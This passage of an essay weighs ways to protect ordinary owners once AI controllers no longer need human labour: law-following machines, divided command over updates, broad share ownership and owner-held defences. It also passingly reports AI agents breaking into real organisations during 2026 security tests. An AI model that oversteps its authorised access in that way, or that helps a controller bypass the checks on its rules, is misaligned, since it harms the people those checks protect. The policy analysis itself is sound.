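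If the agreement holds, no single key-holder can take the shareholder's property, but three of them could take it together and split the proceeds, as the strong members did in the coalition model. The English creditors were safe because people with a veto wanted to protect them. The shareholder would need a similar ally, such as an inspector whom voters could replace. If the machines refused to serve an inspector who ignored the election result, the shareholder's vote would still count even though she had nothing to withhold. The two proposals therefore depend on each other, because law-following machines need somebody to control changes to their rules, and divided command needs machines that reject orders from anyone who has bypassed it.

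### Making everyone an owner

Another idea is to give nearly everyone a share of the machines before they become very valuable. Growiec and colleagues survey several versions. One proposal from 2025 would make large firms transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Firms could contribute according to their domestic sales, so that moving abroad would not reduce their payments. In 2026 Anton Korinek and a co-author proposed broadly distributing shares in AI companies, partly as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop.

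The United States has already taken some small steps. Under a 2025 law, the government offers every citizen born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in stock funds, and contributions start in July 2026. The law was not a response to full automation, but the accounts show how a government could make millions of children shareholders.

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, and would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The host country would regulate the companies and respect the investors' rights. Bostrom argues that this would build on existing corporate law and property norms, and would give people outside the leading country a stake in success.

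People who can't afford shares would get little from this unless someone gave them some, and if they were allowed to sell those shares, they might not keep them for long. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, often to company managers or investment funds. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings in a universal capital scheme. This rule would stop a few buyers from collecting everyone's shares, but it would also stop owners from selling and moving their money when they saw a seizure coming.

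Property spread among many small owners can be hard to defend because each has little reason to act alone. If 100 million people each received $20,000 a year from shares, they would together have $2 trillion a year to defend. But if one person's protest raised the chance of success by one in a million, protesting would be worth only two cents a year to her. A billionaire with a tenth of the shares would have much more reason to hire lawyers or bribe a general. Small owners need an easy way to act together, such as voting, and the people who control enforcement have to respect the result.

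Even people who can vote can lose their property. In 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings into the state system. About 97 per cent moved, the state gained roughly $14 billion in assets, and the governing party won the next election.

Alaska's government has reduced what residents receive from a public fund while leaving the fund itself intact. The state invests part of its oil income in the fund, which pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In most years since 2016, residents have received less than the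 formula used before the veto would have given them.

Broad ownership therefore seems to give people a better claim but not much power to defend it. It would help more if small owners held the same kind of share as the powerful, under the same rules, so that a government could not easily cut their dividends without also cutting those of the powerful. India could end its payments to the princes partly because nobody else received them. Foreign investors in Bostrom's model could also be allies, since a government that seized the company would be taking other governments' property too. They would no longer help if the host country became much stronger than all of them.

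### Defences that owners hold themselves

The remaining approach is to keep people from losing all their leverage. An owner could keep a robot, a battery and solar panels at home, and run software that no company can lock or switch off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay for developing technologies that favour defence over attack and don't depend on a central authority. This would help ordinary owners only if manufacturers sold machines without remote locks and governments allowed such machines.

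Home defences can protect a modest way of life as long as breaking through them costs more than the home's contents are worth. They don't protect shares in a distant factory, so the shareholder's $20,000 a year would need some other defence.

Engineers might give shareholders something like the power to strike by designing a factory's machines to stop unless they received a new code each week from devices belonging to owners of at least half the shares. If the company stopped paying dividends, the owners could withhold the code. But whoever controlled the factory could build other machines without this lock, and the owners would have leverage only until those machines were ready. Thieves or foreign enemies could also stop the factory by stealing enough of the devices.

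More destructive weapons would be harder for a controller to ignore, but also much more dangerous to everyone else. Suppose 100 million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-10-million chance of doing so in any year. There would be ten catastrophes a year on average. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe a year below 1 per cent, each person's chance of causing one would have to be below one in 10 billion. No system for screening owners could plausibly achieve that. A controller would also have a good reason to disarm people before they finished building such weapons, and many people would want it to.

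### Protection without leverage

The proposals differ most in how they would work once the shareholder has lost her job, her power to strike and any other means of punishing a controller who robs her.

| Proposal | What would hold it in place | Would it protect people who can withhold nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following machines | The machines' refusal to act illegally | Yes, while the law protects people and no single party can change the machines |
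| Divided command | Each key-holder's ability to block the others | Only if enough key-holders have some reason to protect them |
| Broad ownership | Voters, courts and larger owners with the same rights | Not by itself |
| Owner-held defences | The cost of breaking or replacing them | No, because the defences are themselves a way to withhold something |

Sceptics can reply that even law-following machines only postpone the problem. The machines protect the shareholder, and the key-holders protect the machines' rules, but nobody can punish the key-holders if they agree to change those rules. The rules would have to survive every emergency, war and ambitious leader, because a controller would need to remove them only once. A party that expected to become the controller would have little reason to accept strong rules today, and might accept only those it knew how to get around. Even a formal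 agreement might not hold, as the treaty the generals signed at Limerick was later broken.

Defenders can answer that no previous ruler had a way to make himself keep a promise. Officials retire, judges fear for their careers and kings leave their thrones to heirs who never made the promise. A well-built machine could follow the same rule a century later without becoming tired, frightened or corrupt. Its developers could test it on millions of simulated illegal orders, and independent inspectors could check the results before it was given power. If human institutions have a 1 per cent chance of breaking a promise in any year, the promise has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Reducing the annual risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that chance to 90 per cent.

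This is the best case for arranging security in advance, because people would need leverage only while setting up the machines and could lose it afterwards. But the 0.1 per cent figure is hoped for rather than measured. The companies that would probably build such machines also made the agents that broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026. A flaw in one widely used model could also cause the machines to break every promise on the same day, which rarely happens with human officials.

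The argument about motives looks less bleak if people bargain soon. William III accepted limits on his power partly because he needed money to fight France. AI companies now want government contracts, electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, and governments want tax revenue and votes. Customers, investors and voters could make their support conditional on independent inspection, divided control over updates and a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. A controller whose machines could already supply everything it wanted would have no reason to accept such conditions.
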